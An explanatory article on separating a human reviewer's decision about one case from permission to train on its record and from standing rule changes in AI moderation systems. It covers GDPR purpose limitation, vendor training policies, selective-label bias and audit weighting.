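# Keeping human review decisions separate from training data and rule changes in deployed AI systems

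## What a human review decides, and what it leaves open

In human review, a person examines a deployed AI system's output or proposed action and decides what happens in that case. Social media companies and online marketplaces use models to screen far more posts and listings than staff could read, and rely on human review for cases that are too unclear to leave to software. The reviewer approves, rejects, edits or escalates, and the system stores this review outcome and any reason the reviewer gave.

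After a case closes, engineers can use the stored outcome as an example to train the next model. Policy staff can also turn it into a standing rule, meaning anything that decides future cases without fresh review. Sometimes review decisions are used for training as a matter of course. Meta, for example, states in a page on how it prioritizes content (updated in November 2024) that it uses the information from every reviewer decision to train its technology.

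### One listing, from score to result

Large marketplaces already combine automation with human review. Etsy's *2024 Transparency Report* describes automated systems working alongside policy specialists, and Amazon's *EU DSA Risk Assessment Report* (2025) describes how Amazon may block or remove a suspect listing or send it to expert investigators. The details are easier to follow in an invented marketplace that bans weapons but allows letter openers.

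A seller submits "Brass dagger letter opener, 22 cm" with two photographs, and the marketplace's model uses the text and pictures to give the listing a score of 0.72. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) treats moderation as producing this kind of score, an estimate of the probability that a piece of content violates a policy. If the marketplace's scores are well calibrated, about 72 of every 100 listings that score 0.72 break the weapons policy.

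Separate software then compares the score with two thresholds that staff chose in advance. It publishes listings below 0.50, blocks those at 0.95 or above, and holds the rest for a person to review. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes the same split between a model that makes the prediction and a separate system that chooses whether to delete the content, demote it or send it to reviewers. *Image Matters* (2019) describes an older e-commerce system that automatically removed product images its detectors flagged with high confidence and sent low-confidence flags to manual review.

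The letter opener therefore goes into a review queue. The reviewer sees the listing, the score and the relevant policy clause, but neither photograph shows the edge of the blade. She writes to the seller, who replies that the edge is blunt and attaches a close-up. She approves the listing with the note "blunt edge, seller confirmed", and it goes live.

Her approval is an override because it replaces the system's result, a hold, for this one listing. It is weak evidence that anything is wrong with the model. Even if the model's scores are accurate, reviewers should clear about 28 of every hundred listings it scores at 0.72.

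The outcome may also change later. If she had rejected the listing, the seller might have appealed and another reviewer might have reversed her decision. Such appeals are becoming more common. Claudia, who leads Etsy's Trust & Safety team, announced in *New ways to navigate listing removals* that all sellers will be able to appeal listing decisions in most policy areas by the end of 2026. Steiner (2026) reported in *Etsy to Work on Letting Sellers Appeal Listing Policy Violations* that, until this year's expansion, these appeals covered only Etsy's Creativity Standards. If a marketplace copies outcomes into its training data every night, some will be out of date within weeks.

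### Three questions behind one click

The reviewer was deciding only what should happen to this letter opener. But the marketplace may have built its software so that her click also determines whether it may train a model on the case record and whether it will treat similar listings differently in the future.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs on a set of examples come close to the labels, which are the answers attached to those examples. Retraining repeats the process with newer examples and produces a new version of the model. A reviewer's click doesn't immediately change the live model, but it can affect a later version if, say, a scheduled job copies every reviewed listing into the training set. Whoever wrote that job has decided to use thousands of cases for training, probably without thinking of it as a decision. A training permission, which is a recorded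 authorisation to use a given record for training, makes that decision visible.

The third question concerns standing rules. *SoK* (2022), a survey of content moderation research, gives the simple example of a platform that deletes any post once enough users flag it. Amazon says it has more than ten thousand keyword-based algorithms for product safety and compliance, and that it added over three thousand heuristic rules after studying what was driving counterfeit complaints. In the invented marketplace, a rule might be to publish any listing with "letter opener" in the title. Thresholds are standing rules too. If the marketplace had raised its lower threshold from 0.50 to 0.75, it would have published the brass dagger without review, along with every other listing that scores between those two numbers, including listings for sharp daggers.

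Answering yes or no to each of the three questions gives eight possible combinations. A single button that ties the answers together offers only two: approve the listing, train on it as acceptable and pass similar listings, or reject it, train on it as a violation and block similar listings. The best choice for the letter opener is probably one of the other six. The listing should go live. However, a private message settled the matter, and the model never receives that message as input, so a training example built from the title and original photographs would lack the reason for its label. One blunt letter opener is also weak evidence for a rule about letter openers in general.

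The three questions normally belong to different people.

| Question | Who normally decides | What the answer affects | How to undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to this listing? | The reviewer | One listing and its seller | Reverse the outcome, for instance on appeal |
| May its record train a model? | The data owner or privacy lead | Potentially every case the next model scores | Remove the record and retrain |
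| Will future listings get different treatment? | The policy owner | Every listing that matches the rule | Withdraw the rule and recheck the cases it decided |

People have authority over different decisions partly because they know different things. The reviewer has examined this letter opener and knows the weapons policy. She has no particular reason to know whether the marketplace has the data rights to train on a seller's private message. She also hasn't looked at the few hundred other letter openers on the site, which a policy owner would want to do before exempting them all.

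The consequences of a mistake also differ. A wrong approval puts one sharp blade on sale. A wrong rule repeats the error on every matching listing until someone withdraws it, but staff can at least find and read the rule. A wrong training example is harder to trace because training spreads its influence across the whole model.

Sometimes one person holds more than one of these roles. *SoK* notes that Reddit moderators both create and enforce local rules under the platform's own. A small marketplace may have a single employee who reviews listings, writes the policy and looks after the data. She still has to make three decisions, each requiring different information. At a much larger company, Meta, expert teams set policies, train models and check their performance, and also make the final decision in high-impact cases such as appeals against account disablement, according to *Transforming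 content enforcement with AI* (2026).

### The production record and ground truth

The marketplace's database now holds an entry for the letter opener that lists the score, the hold, the reviewer's name, the approval, the time and the note. Entries like this make up the production record, the authoritative account of what the live system and its reviewers decided. Ground truth is the correct answer for the case, established independently of both the system and the original review. If the seller lied and the blade is sharp, the approval was wrong, but the production record is still accurate because the reviewer did approve the listing.

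Counts drawn from a production record need the same care. Etsy removed twice as many listings for policy violations in 2023 as in 2022, and credited most of the rise to better automated detection. Removals then fell by 25% in 2024. Neither figure measures how many listings broke the rules.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how far recorded decisions can differ from the truth. Two of the paper's co-authors independently judged posts from the social network Bluesky as safe or unsafe, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.813 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Of the posts that Bluesky had moderated, they judged 83.7% unsafe and the other 16.3%, about one in six, safe. Among posts drawn at random, they judged 2.7% unsafe.

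Bluesky's record was mostly right about the posts it covered, but it missed some harmful posts. By the researchers' standard, an engineer who trained a model on every moderated post as an example of unsafe content would mislabel about one in six. That standard is also a human judgement, and part of the disagreement may arise because the researchers read the same policy differently from Bluesky's staff. Unlike the production record, though, the researchers' judgement is independent.

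Independent answers are often hard to get. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies of how organisations put responsible-AI principles into practice, notes that ground truth in live systems is frequently delayed, costly or unavailable. Sometimes the system's own action prevents anyone from observing it. In the paper's medical example, a high-risk prediction triggers an intervention that prevents the harm, so nobody can tell whether the prediction was correct. The same problem arises in marketplaces. If the reviewer had blocked the letter opener, no buyer would have received it and reported that it was blunt.

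### Why teams combine the three

The motives for combining the decisions are good. Labels cost money, and the marketplace has already paid a trained person to judge the letter opener. Throwing that judgment away and hiring someone else to label old listings looks wasteful.

Review outcomes are also recent. Training data goes out of date as sellers find new ways to break the rules and companies revise their policies. Amazon describes a "closed feedback loop" in which valid infringement notices and customer complaints go into its machine learning. Amazon also adds new information to its product-safety tools every day.

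Reviewing the same item repeatedly is also tedious. A reviewer who has cleared the same brass letter opener from fifteen sellers will reasonably ask why she has to see the sixteenth. Software handles such repetition well, and Meta already acts automatically on new content that matches or nearly matches content it has found in violation.

Routine review may not produce the labels a model needs, even if those labels are unbiased. Meta says that its reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on content that users had reported, much of it minor or plainly harmless, and that many of their decisions therefore "weren't that useful" for improving its technology. Meta responded by changing which cases reach reviewers first.

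Reuse of review outcomes can still be justified, but the claim to be tested is that each reuse needs its own decision by someone with the authority and information to make it. That decision may be quick and may cover a whole batch of records, but it still takes staff time and delays corrections. If review outcomes were nearly always correct, typical of future cases and free of restrictions on their use, a second decision would add little except delay, and it would be better to join review decisions, training data and rule changes in one process. The case for separate decisions therefore depends largely on how often those conditions fail and how much staff time and delay the extra decision adds.

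Some existing systems decide separately whether a past moderation decision should affect later ones. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes CaseLaw, a moderation system that consults a library of past cases instead of retraining a model. Each stored case that is similar enough to a new post counts as a vote on it, so adding a case to the library affects later posts straight away. Logged moderation cases first go into a temporary repository, where human moderators audit a sample to check whether the recorded labels agree with their own judgement under the current policy. Batches that fall short stay out of the library for correction and further review.

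*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a system that puts the barrier between labeling and enforcement. A model's labels help to build training data, but they cannot by themselves remove a video or reduce its reach, because a separate pipeline with its own review and appeal stages takes those actions. The system deliberately feeds labels corrected on appeal back into training. Both accounts show that the separation is workable in practice, but a description of a design cannot establish how much the separation improves results.

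Nakrani reaches a similar view from experience in *Human in the Loop Is an Incomplete Sentence*, a self-published book chapter, arguing that a reviewer who edits a draft is not automatically creating training data. The chapter proposes a minimum record for each review, which lists the reviewer's decision separately from whether the case should join the set used to test the model. The record has no field for training permission or for any effect on future cases. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it shows that even a careful template can leave out two of the three questions.

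### A practice without a settled name

The practice of keeping these decisions apart has no standard name, but its parts come from several fields. The idea that permission to use data for one purpose may not extend to another comes from privacy law. Version records and release checks come from machine-learning operations (MLOps), the engineering discipline of running models in live use. Appeals and second reviews come from content moderation. Regulated industries such as aviation and rail have long practised formal change control, and Nirujan and colleagues describe work in both that links model updates to renewed safety evaluation.

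The most familiar phrase, "human in the loop", is ambiguous. *SoK* uses it for training in which the AI receives human input in order to improve. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* uses it for a system that escalates uncertain cases to people. A company could truthfully claim a human in the loop under either meaning, and its customers would not know which one it meant.

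There is little research on how to use human review decisions in deployed AI systems. Many of the studies reviewed by Nirujan and colleagues acknowledge a need for human review, but fewer offer concrete mechanisms for assigning responsibility or bringing human decisions into production workflows. Their chart of the studies by theme and stage of development has 34 entries under model deployment and 30 under monitoring, but only one under data labelling, the stage at which a reviewer's decision would become a training example. They also warn that terminology in the field is fragmented. Their own screening supports this, since two of them initially had low agreement (a kappa of 0.28) on which full papers belonged in the review. The open questions they list include when a person should step in, which cases should come first, who should review them, how to resolve disagreements, and how to use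 expert feedback in later monitoring and assurance decisions.

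## Who can permit a reviewed case to be used for training

The reviewer who cleared the brass letter opener had authority over only that listing. The record of her decision also contains the seller's photographs and his private message, and another company may own the software that stores it. Her approval therefore doesn't settle whether anyone may train a model on the record.

### Four parties to one record

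Suppose the marketplace rents its screening model from a vendor that serves thirty marketplaces, and the vendor wants to train its next model on reviewed listings from all of them. Four parties then have some claim on the letter opener's record.

The record concerns the seller. He sent the message and the close-up to get a listing approved, and he may have included his name or address. European data protection law gives him rights over such personal data, no matter which company stores it.

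The marketplace, which is the vendor's business customer, collected the data and answers to the seller for what happens to that data. It may have promised sellers that it would use their messages only to resolve problems with listings. It may also object to the training for commercial reasons, since the vendor's next model will serve its competitors too.

The reviewer supplied the judgement that would become the label. Her employer normally decides how to use work it has paid for, so her claim to a say in that use depends largely on her contract and local employment law. She still has an interest in whether the case is used for training, particularly if the new model will do her job.

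The vendor operates the model and can copy any record on its servers into a training set, so it is best placed to do so without asking.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines two of these roles. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. In this example, the marketplace is the controller and the vendor is its processor. The AI company Anthropic makes the same distinction for its Claude models. Its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* identifies the commercial customer as the controller wherever Anthropic acts as its processor.

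If the vendor took the reviewer's approval as permission to train, it would collect only acceptable listings, and its training data would include no rejected items such as daggers. A system that ties training to review therefore has to count rejections as permission too, which means it uses cases for training regardless of whether the reviewer thinks it should.

### GitHub's change of April 2026

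GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, recently had to decide how to treat several of these parties. Its coding assistant, Copilot, suggests code as a developer types. The developer accepts, edits or ignores each suggestion, so each acceptance is a small human review.

Since 24 April 2026, GitHub's policy for individuals on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans has been to train its models on these interactions unless the user opts out. The data includes suggestions the user accepted or modified, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, prompts, file names and surrounding code. GitHub may share this data with its affiliates, including Microsoft, but not with outside model providers.

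GitHub doesn't train on interactions from its Business and Enterprise plans, or from code repositories that an enterprise owns. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) explains that separate data protection agreements govern accounts provided by organisations. For individual accounts, GitHub doesn't train on stored private repositories, but it may train on pieces of their code that Copilot processes while the developer is working.

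GitHub also honored earlier refusals, so anyone who had already switched off data collection for product improvements stays out of training unless they opt in. This is sensible, since a person who objected to the narrower use would probably object to the wider one. But GitHub enrolled the people who had left the old setting on, although they had not agreed to model training either.

GitHub justifies the change by saying it improves quality. It first built its models from public code and hand-written samples, then added interaction data from Microsoft employees, and reports that developers accepted more suggestions in several programming languages. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* notes that this evidence comes from internal testing, and GitHub's announcement gives no figures. Developers can also accept incorrect suggestions, so a higher acceptance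 rate does not establish that more suggestions are correct. A real improvement would support training on real interactions, but it would have no bearing on whether people who do nothing should count as willing.

Critics object mainly to that default. HotHardware's *GitHub Reverses Course And Will Train AI On Your Copilot Data* found GitHub's rationale reasonable but reported 172 downvotes and 66 mostly negative comments on the company's discussion thread. People who post in such threads are not a representative sample of Copilot users, so these numbers show little more than that some developers were angry.

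The default matters because most people leave settings alone. Suppose a service has 10,000 users and only 500 of them will ever change a training setting. The service gets data from 9,500 people if it trains unless users refuse, but from 500 if it trains only when users agree. The difference is 9,000 people who have expressed no opinion. A company that wants varied data therefore has a reason to prefer the first design, and GitHub says it wants to improve performance across a more diverse range of uses.

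An employee can't give permission on an employer's behalf through a personal setting either. If a developer uses a personal Copilot plan on her university's code and leaves the default setting unchanged, she offers GitHub material she has no right to share. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* requires staff who use Copilot on university-owned or sponsored code to do so through licences that the university manages. They may use a personal plan only if they have turned AI training off and obtained written approval in advance.

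### What a thumbs rating releases

Chat services collect a similar review outcome when a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer. This section covers what that click permits, especially when the user has already told the company not to train on their conversations. A later section covers how companies turn the ratings into a training signal.

OpenAI and Anthropic both let consumers opt out of training, but both make an exception for feedback. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if an opted-out user rates a response, the company may train on the whole conversation. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since 8 October 2025, says the company "will use" material for training if the user gives feedback on it, even if they have opted out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* adds that the company stores the whole related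 conversation for up to five years and detaches it from the user's ID before using it.

This exception is defensible because a rating is hard to interpret without the text it refers to, and the user chose to send it. OpenAI's feedback form also carries a notice that the company may train on the current chat. Since users can see this notice when they click, sending feedback is better evidence of permission than silence.

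However, the exception combines two decisions that a user may want to make separately. Suppose someone asks ten questions about her father's illness and marks the last answer down because it gives the wrong date. This releases all ten questions and answers for training, although nobody has asked her father for permission. The thumbs buttons don't let her report the mistake while keeping the conversation out of training.

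The companies' published terms differ more on conversations that their systems flag for safety review. Anthropic lists these as a second exception to the opt-out and says it will train on them to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its policies or advance its safety research. Its consumer help page has narrower wording, which covers detecting violations of its usage policy and enforcing that policy, including by training models for its Safeguards team, but doesn't mention safety research in general. The terms are the contract, so a cautious user should assume the wider wording applies.

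OpenAI's documents contain no equally direct statement. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated in June, allows the company to monitor content for misuse and to keep content that it has banned. For model training, the policy mentions two conditions, an enabled setting or feedback from the user, and a safety flag is neither. In its consumer help pages, OpenAI lists abuse investigations among the reasons staff may read a conversation, but applies the words "unless you have opted out" only to model improvement. It also says it may send selected content to contractors for "data annotation and safety purposes". None of this gives OpenAI a right to train on flagged conversations after a user opts out, but OpenAI doesn't clearly promise not to.

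| Consumer conversation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| User has opted out and does nothing more | No training on new conversations | No training, unless flagged for safety |
| User has opted out, then rates an answer | May train on the whole conversation | May train on the whole conversation ("will" in the terms) |
| System flags it for safety review | Staff may read it; no training exception in the policy's entry on model training | May train on it despite the opt-out |

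Anthropic's safety exception has a practical justification. People who misuse a model have good reason to opt out, and excluding their conversations would remove many of the most useful examples for training a detector. But a flag is only a suspicion, and a user whose innocent conversation is flagged loses the protection of the opt-out without having done anything to forfeit it.

Both exceptions are older than Anthropic's current default. Its February 2024 terms ruled out training on non-public material except after feedback or a trust and safety flag. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports the later change to training on consumer chats unless users opt out. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) lists no change to either exception in its summary of the July 2026 revision.

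Business customers start from the opposite default. Neither company trains on their data unless they allow it, but here too a rating can release a conversation. The commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company may train on a chat once a member of the organisation has rated it. An employee who rates a chat could therefore release a client's confidential document that was pasted into it. Anthropic lets the organisation's owners switch off the rating buttons, and OpenAI gives organisations a similar setting for the feedback button in its developer Playground. These settings let a business customer decide in advance that its staff may judge answers without being able to release the data.

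### Purpose limitation and the processor

European law addresses the same problem through a principle called purpose limitation. Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires companies to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids later uses that are incompatible with them. It doesn't ban all reuse, so the argument is usually about whether the new use is compatible with the original purpose.

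Article 6(4) lists what a controller must consider when the new use doesn't rest on consent or on a specific law. Applied to the letter opener, the list looks like this:

- The link between the purposes. The marketplace collected the data to check a listing against its weapons policy. Training its own weapons model is a close relative of that purpose, and training a vendor's general model is a more distant one.
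- The context of collection. Sellers know that listings are public. A seller who answers a reviewer's question probably expects a person to read the reply, and may not expect anything more.
- The nature of the data. A picture of a blade is rarely sensitive, but a scan of an identity document might be, and the law gives special protection to health data and criminal records.
- The consequences for the person. A new model could treat this seller's future listings differently, or could reproduce text from his message.
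- Safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

On these facts the marketplace could probably justify training its own model on the listing text, the original photographs and the outcome, but it would have more trouble justifying the use of the private message. It would also have to tell sellers about the new purpose before starting. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) argues that questions about legal basis and retention change as a system collects, infers, generates or acts on information, so an answer given at collection may not hold later.

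A company can have a compatible purpose for training on a person's data without having that person's consent. In Europe, GitHub and OpenAI both base their training on "legitimate interests", a ground that allows a company to process data for its own ends unless the person's rights outweigh them. The person can object, but the company doesn't have to ask first. A training permission may therefore record only the operator's own legal assessment, and it should be labelled as such when it does.

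The vendor has less authority than the marketplace to permit training. Under Article 28, the vendor, as a processor, may handle personal data only on its client's documented instructions. If it trains models for its own benefit, it is choosing the purpose itself, so the law treats it as a controller for that use, with a controller's duties.

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, published guidance in January 2022 on when a client may let its processor reuse data. The client must first test whether the particular reuse is compatible with the original purpose, then authorise it in writing. A general clause that lets the processor reuse the data however it likes is not enough. The people concerned must also be told about the reuse, and the processor needs its own legal basis for it. The CNIL thought improving a cloud service could be compatible, with safeguards such as anonymisation,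 but using the data to find sales leads would be hard to justify.

The vendor with thirty clients therefore faces thirty compatibility tests and up to thirty refusals. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to recognise AI development as a possible legitimate interest, with safeguards and a right to object. That proposal addressed the legal basis for training and would not by itself free a processor from its client's instructions.

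### The reviewers' own claim

Privacy law gives reviewers little control over how their judgements are used, and a labour dispute in Berlin shows why they might want more. On 23 July 2025, TikTok staff there held a one-day strike organised by the trade union ver.di. In *TikTok content moderators in Germany strike over AI taking their jobs*, Desmarais reported the union's estimate that about 150 employees would lose their jobs to AI and outside contractors. The cuts would close the German Trust and Safety department, which moderates content, and affect staff who work with video creators.

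The union, quoted in heise online's *Berlin*, said of the moderators: "they have trained the AI themselves – now they are to be replaced". It also argued that the software made dangerous mistakes because it didn't understand context, for example by marking posts with rainbow flags as hate speech.

TikTok told Desmarais that it was discussing a proposal to consolidate the team "into fewer locations to streamline workflows and improve efficiency" with a works council, the body that represents staff within a German company. It also said it was investing 2 billion dollars in Trust and Safety that year. In the quoted statement, TikTok didn't confirm the figure of 150 jobs, and it neither accepted nor denied the claim about training.

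That claim is plausible, since Meta openly trains on its reviewers' decisions, but neither report establishes which records trained which model. The reports also disagree on details of the AI. heise online says it was developed in China, while Desmarais says ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, trained it.

The strikers asked for longer notice periods and severance pay worth three years' salary, neither of which would have given them a say over training data. Asking each reviewer for consent might not have helped much, because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse a request from their employer. An operator that wants to train on its reviewers' judgements would do better to state this in the reviewers' contracts, or agree it with their representatives, before the review work begins.

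### A permission field

The practical remedy is to store training permission and the review outcome in separate fields of the case record. When the reviewer submits a decision, only the outcome field changes. The permission field is set to "refused" until someone with authority changes it.

Even with refusal as the default, the privacy lead could assess a whole category of records, such as public listing text for one marketplace's weapons model, and permit the use of thousands at once, so each seller wouldn't have to opt in. Records that nobody has assessed stay out of the training data.

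One field for the whole record would be too blunt, because different parts come from different people. The letter opener's entry might look like this:

| Part of the record | Source | Permitted purpose | Permission | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title and original photographs | Seller's public listing | Marketplace's own weapons model | Granted by privacy lead | March 2028 |
| Private message and close-up | Seller's reply to reviewer | None | Refused by default | None |
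| Approval | Reviewer | Marketplace's own weapons model | Granted under staff agreement | March 2028 |
| Note: "blunt edge, seller confirmed" | Reviewer, from the private message | None | Refused by default | None |

The note is easy to overlook. The reviewer wrote it, but she was repeating what the seller had told her in private, so he has a claim to it as well as she does.

The software checks permissions when it builds a training set. It includes a part only if the permission is "granted", the purpose matches the model engineers are about to train, and the expiry date hasn't passed. If any value is missing, it leaves the part out. The check should happen at this point because months may pass between a review and the next training run, and in that time the seller may object or the marketplace may end its contract. The software should also save a list of the records it used, since without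 one nobody can later find out which models a given record influenced.

Requiring these permissions reduces the data available for training. Suppose the vendor holds 10,000 reviewed records, clients refuse permission for 30% of them, and sellers object to the use of 5% of the rest. The vendor can use 10,000 × 0.70 × 0.95 = 6,650 records, about two thirds. The missing records won't be a random sample. For example, if the marketplace for antique knives refuses, the next model may be trained on very few cases involving antique knives.

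Parts of this design already exist in commercial products. OpenAI leaves data sharing off by default for organisations' evaluation and fine-tuning data, and account owners can turn it on for selected projects and off again later. GitHub promises that a user's opt-out will "travel with the data" when it shares the data with affiliates. This promise is hard to keep because every company that receives a copy has to run the same check.

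### What withdrawal can undo

If the seller withdraws his permission, the privacy lead changes the field and the next training set omits his listing. The companies above make similar promises. After an opt-out, GitHub stops collecting data "from that point forward", and OpenAI doesn't train on new conversations. Anthropic says it won't use a deleted conversation in future training. All three commitments concern the future, partly because it is very difficult to correct a trained model one record at a time.

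Deleting a stored record after training doesn't change the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts in small steps. Subtracting the change the record made doesn't undo its effect either, because the size of each step depends on where earlier examples left the weight. For example, a weight might start at 0.500. The letter opener's record raises it by 0.010 to 0.510, and the next record lowers it by 0.004 to 0.506. Without the letter opener's record, the next record would have lowered the weight by only 0.002, from 0.500 to 0.498. Subtracting 0.010 from 0.506 gives 0.496 instead of 0.498, and a real model has billions of weights and a very large number of training steps.

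Models can memorise some of their training text, particularly text that is repeated or unusual, although one listing usually has very little influence and Anthropic points out that models don't store text like a database. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Anthropic warns users that their rights over training data are limited and that acting on a request can be complex.

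Detaching conversations from user IDs protects privacy but can make withdrawal harder still, because the company may be unable to find a user's conversation when asked to remove it. OpenAI makes an exception to its usual 30-day deletion period for content already de-identified and separated from an account. An operator can partly avoid this problem by keeping a protected table that links coded records to people, but the table is itself personal data that someone could steal.

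The reliable way to remove a record's influence is to retrain the model without it. Few operators will do that for one seller, so withdrawals usually take effect at the next scheduled retraining. If the marketplace retrains every three months, a seller who objects the day after a run will wait nearly three months for a model trained without his listing. Engineers must also start that retraining from weights that predate his record. If they start from the current model to save computing time, the weights will still carry his listing's influence, even though the new training set omits it.

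## Why review decisions can make poor training labels

Suppose the marketplace's privacy lead has allowed engineers to use every review outcome as a training label. Most of those labels will be right. But the current model determined which listings the reviewers saw, and its flags may have influenced their decisions. Both effects can pass the current model's mistakes on to the next one, and engineers can't detect those mistakes from the production record alone.

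### Selective labels

A listing gets a human label only if someone reviews it. Researchers call labels selective when an earlier decision determines which cases get labeled. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea in machine learning to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Medical statisticians had described a similar problem, verification bias, by 1983. If doctors order a definitive test mainly for patients who already look ill, their records will give a misleading picture of a cheaper test's accuracy.

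Bail decisions are a common example. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, courts use software to predict whether a defendant would miss a hearing or commit another crime if released. When a judge detains someone, nobody can observe either outcome, so the outcome data cover only the people judges released.

In the marketplace, engineers want P(bad | features), the share of all listings with certain features that break the policy. Review records give P(bad | features, reviewed), the share among listings that reached a reviewer. Suppose 200 listings have "letter opener" in the title and 10 of them (5%) are really weapons. The current model, which also uses each seller's complaint history, sends 20 of the 200 to review, including 8 of the weapons. Among the reviewed listings, 40% are weapons. If the next model uses only titles and photographs and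 trains only on reviewed listings, it will rate letter openers as eight times riskier than they are.

This gap closes if both models use the same features, because the current model then sends to review either all or none of the listings with identical features. But where it sends none, engineers have no labels, and the next model has to extrapolate from other kinds of listing. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an extreme example in which everyone the model accepts has the same feature value and the same outcome. A successor trained only on those people would have no examples of the other outcome.

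### The model feedback loop

Retraining a model on selective labels creates a feedback loop. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) sorted the feedback loops described in 24 papers into five types. In one type, the ML model feedback loop, a system's decisions affect which examples enter the data used to train or test later versions. For example, a hiring model only gets data on the skills of candidates the company hired.

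Retraining creates this ML model feedback loop only if the system's decisions affect which examples enter the dataset. The marketplace could avoid the loop by picking 500 listings at random each month, having people judge them without seeing the model's score, and training only on those. Pagan and colleagues point out that feedback loops can reduce bias as well as reinforce it, so finding one is a reason to measure its effect.

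An outcome feedback loop is different because the decision changes the result before anyone records it. For example, a lender that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Outcome feedback loops are common in hospitals.

*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) gives a formula for how selection distorts training data in a system where one component decides which actions another may carry out. Each type of example makes up a share of the training data proportional to its frequency times its chance of being selected. Suppose antique knives make up 2% of listings, and reviewers see 60% of them but only 5% of everything else. Antique knives then make up 0.02 × 0.60 / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05), or about 20%, of the reviewed listings. But if the model wrongly scores a type of listing as safe, reviewers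 never see those listings and never correct the score.

### Ten thousand listings

To see the effect on the labels, suppose we know which listings break the weapons policy, though a real marketplace wouldn't. Sellers submit 10,000 listings, and 500 of them break the policy. The model flags 600 for review, including 400 that break it. Reviewers correctly confirm 380 of those 400 flags. They also wrongly confirm 80 of the other 200 flags, partly because seeing a flag sways them.

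Engineers then build a training set in which every unreviewed listing counts as good:

| Listings | Number | Labelled bad | Labelled good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, really bad | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| Flagged, really good | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Not flagged, really bad | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Not flagged, really good | 9,300 | 0 | 9,300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 460 | 9,540 |

Of the 460 "bad" labels, 380 are right and 80 are on honest sellers' listings. The other 120 bad listings are labeled "good". Only 200 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, so the team could truthfully describe its training set as 98% accurate, even though 24% of the bad listings have the wrong label. The number of "bad" labels is also close to the true number of bad listings, 500, but only because the two kinds of error partly cancel.

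Testing the model on the same labels makes it look better than it is. Only listings that the model flagged are labelled bad, so it appears to catch 100% of violations, when it actually catches 400 of 500, or 80%. Reviewers upheld 460 of its 600 flags, so 77% appear correct, when the true figure is 67%. A new model that caught some of the 100 missed violations would score worse on this test, because each catch would count as a false alarm.

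Leaving out the unreviewed listings doesn't solve the problem. The training set would then have 600 examples, 77% of them labelled bad, whereas only 5% of all listings are bad. Without an adjustment, the next model would tend to give ordinary listings scores that are far too high. The training set would also include none of the 100 bad listings that the previous model missed.

### Auditing listings that nobody reviewed

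The marketplace can learn about the missing listings by reviewing a random sample of them. The model left 9,400 listings unflagged, of which 100 are bad. If staff audit 500 of the unflagged listings, they will find 500 × 100 / 9,400, or about 5.3, bad listings on average.

Each audited listing represents 9,400 / 500 = 18.8 unflagged listings, so engineers give it a weight of 18.8 in training. The 5.3 bad listings then count as 5.3 × 18.8, or about 100, which makes up for the missing 100. Audited good listings get the same weight, and flagged listings keep a weight of 1 because reviewers saw all of them.

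The general method is inverse-probability weighting. If listing i had probability p_i of being reviewed, and y_i is 1 for a bad listing and 0 for a good one, the estimated number of bad listings is:

estimated total = sum of y_i / p_i over all reviewed listings

Weighting each reviewed listing by 1 / p_i, where p_i is its chance of review, gives the right total on average. A listing with a one-in-ten chance of review is included a tenth of the time and counts as ten listings when it is. In training, engineers multiply each example's error by the same weight, so the model fits the whole population of listings rather than just the reviewed ones.

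*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out the two assumptions under which data like these give a single answer. Every kind of case must have some chance of being labelled, and among cases with the same recorded information, that chance must not depend on the correct label. A planned audit satisfies both because staff set the probabilities. Old review records often don't. If reviewers chose listings on a hunch, nobody recorded the probability of choosing each one, and the hunch may have reflected information missing from the record.

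*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* explains that adding randomness to the choice of which flagged listings to review fails when there is a hard threshold, because listings below the threshold still have no chance of selection. The random choice has to include them.

Audits also give noisy estimates and add to reviewers' work. One audit of 500 listings might find three bad ones, which gives an estimate of 56, and another might find eight, which gives 150. Over many audits, the estimates would have a standard deviation of about 42 around the true 100. Auditing 2,000 listings would cut that to about 19. Reviewers already handle 600 flagged listings, so even the smaller audit would raise their workload by 83%.

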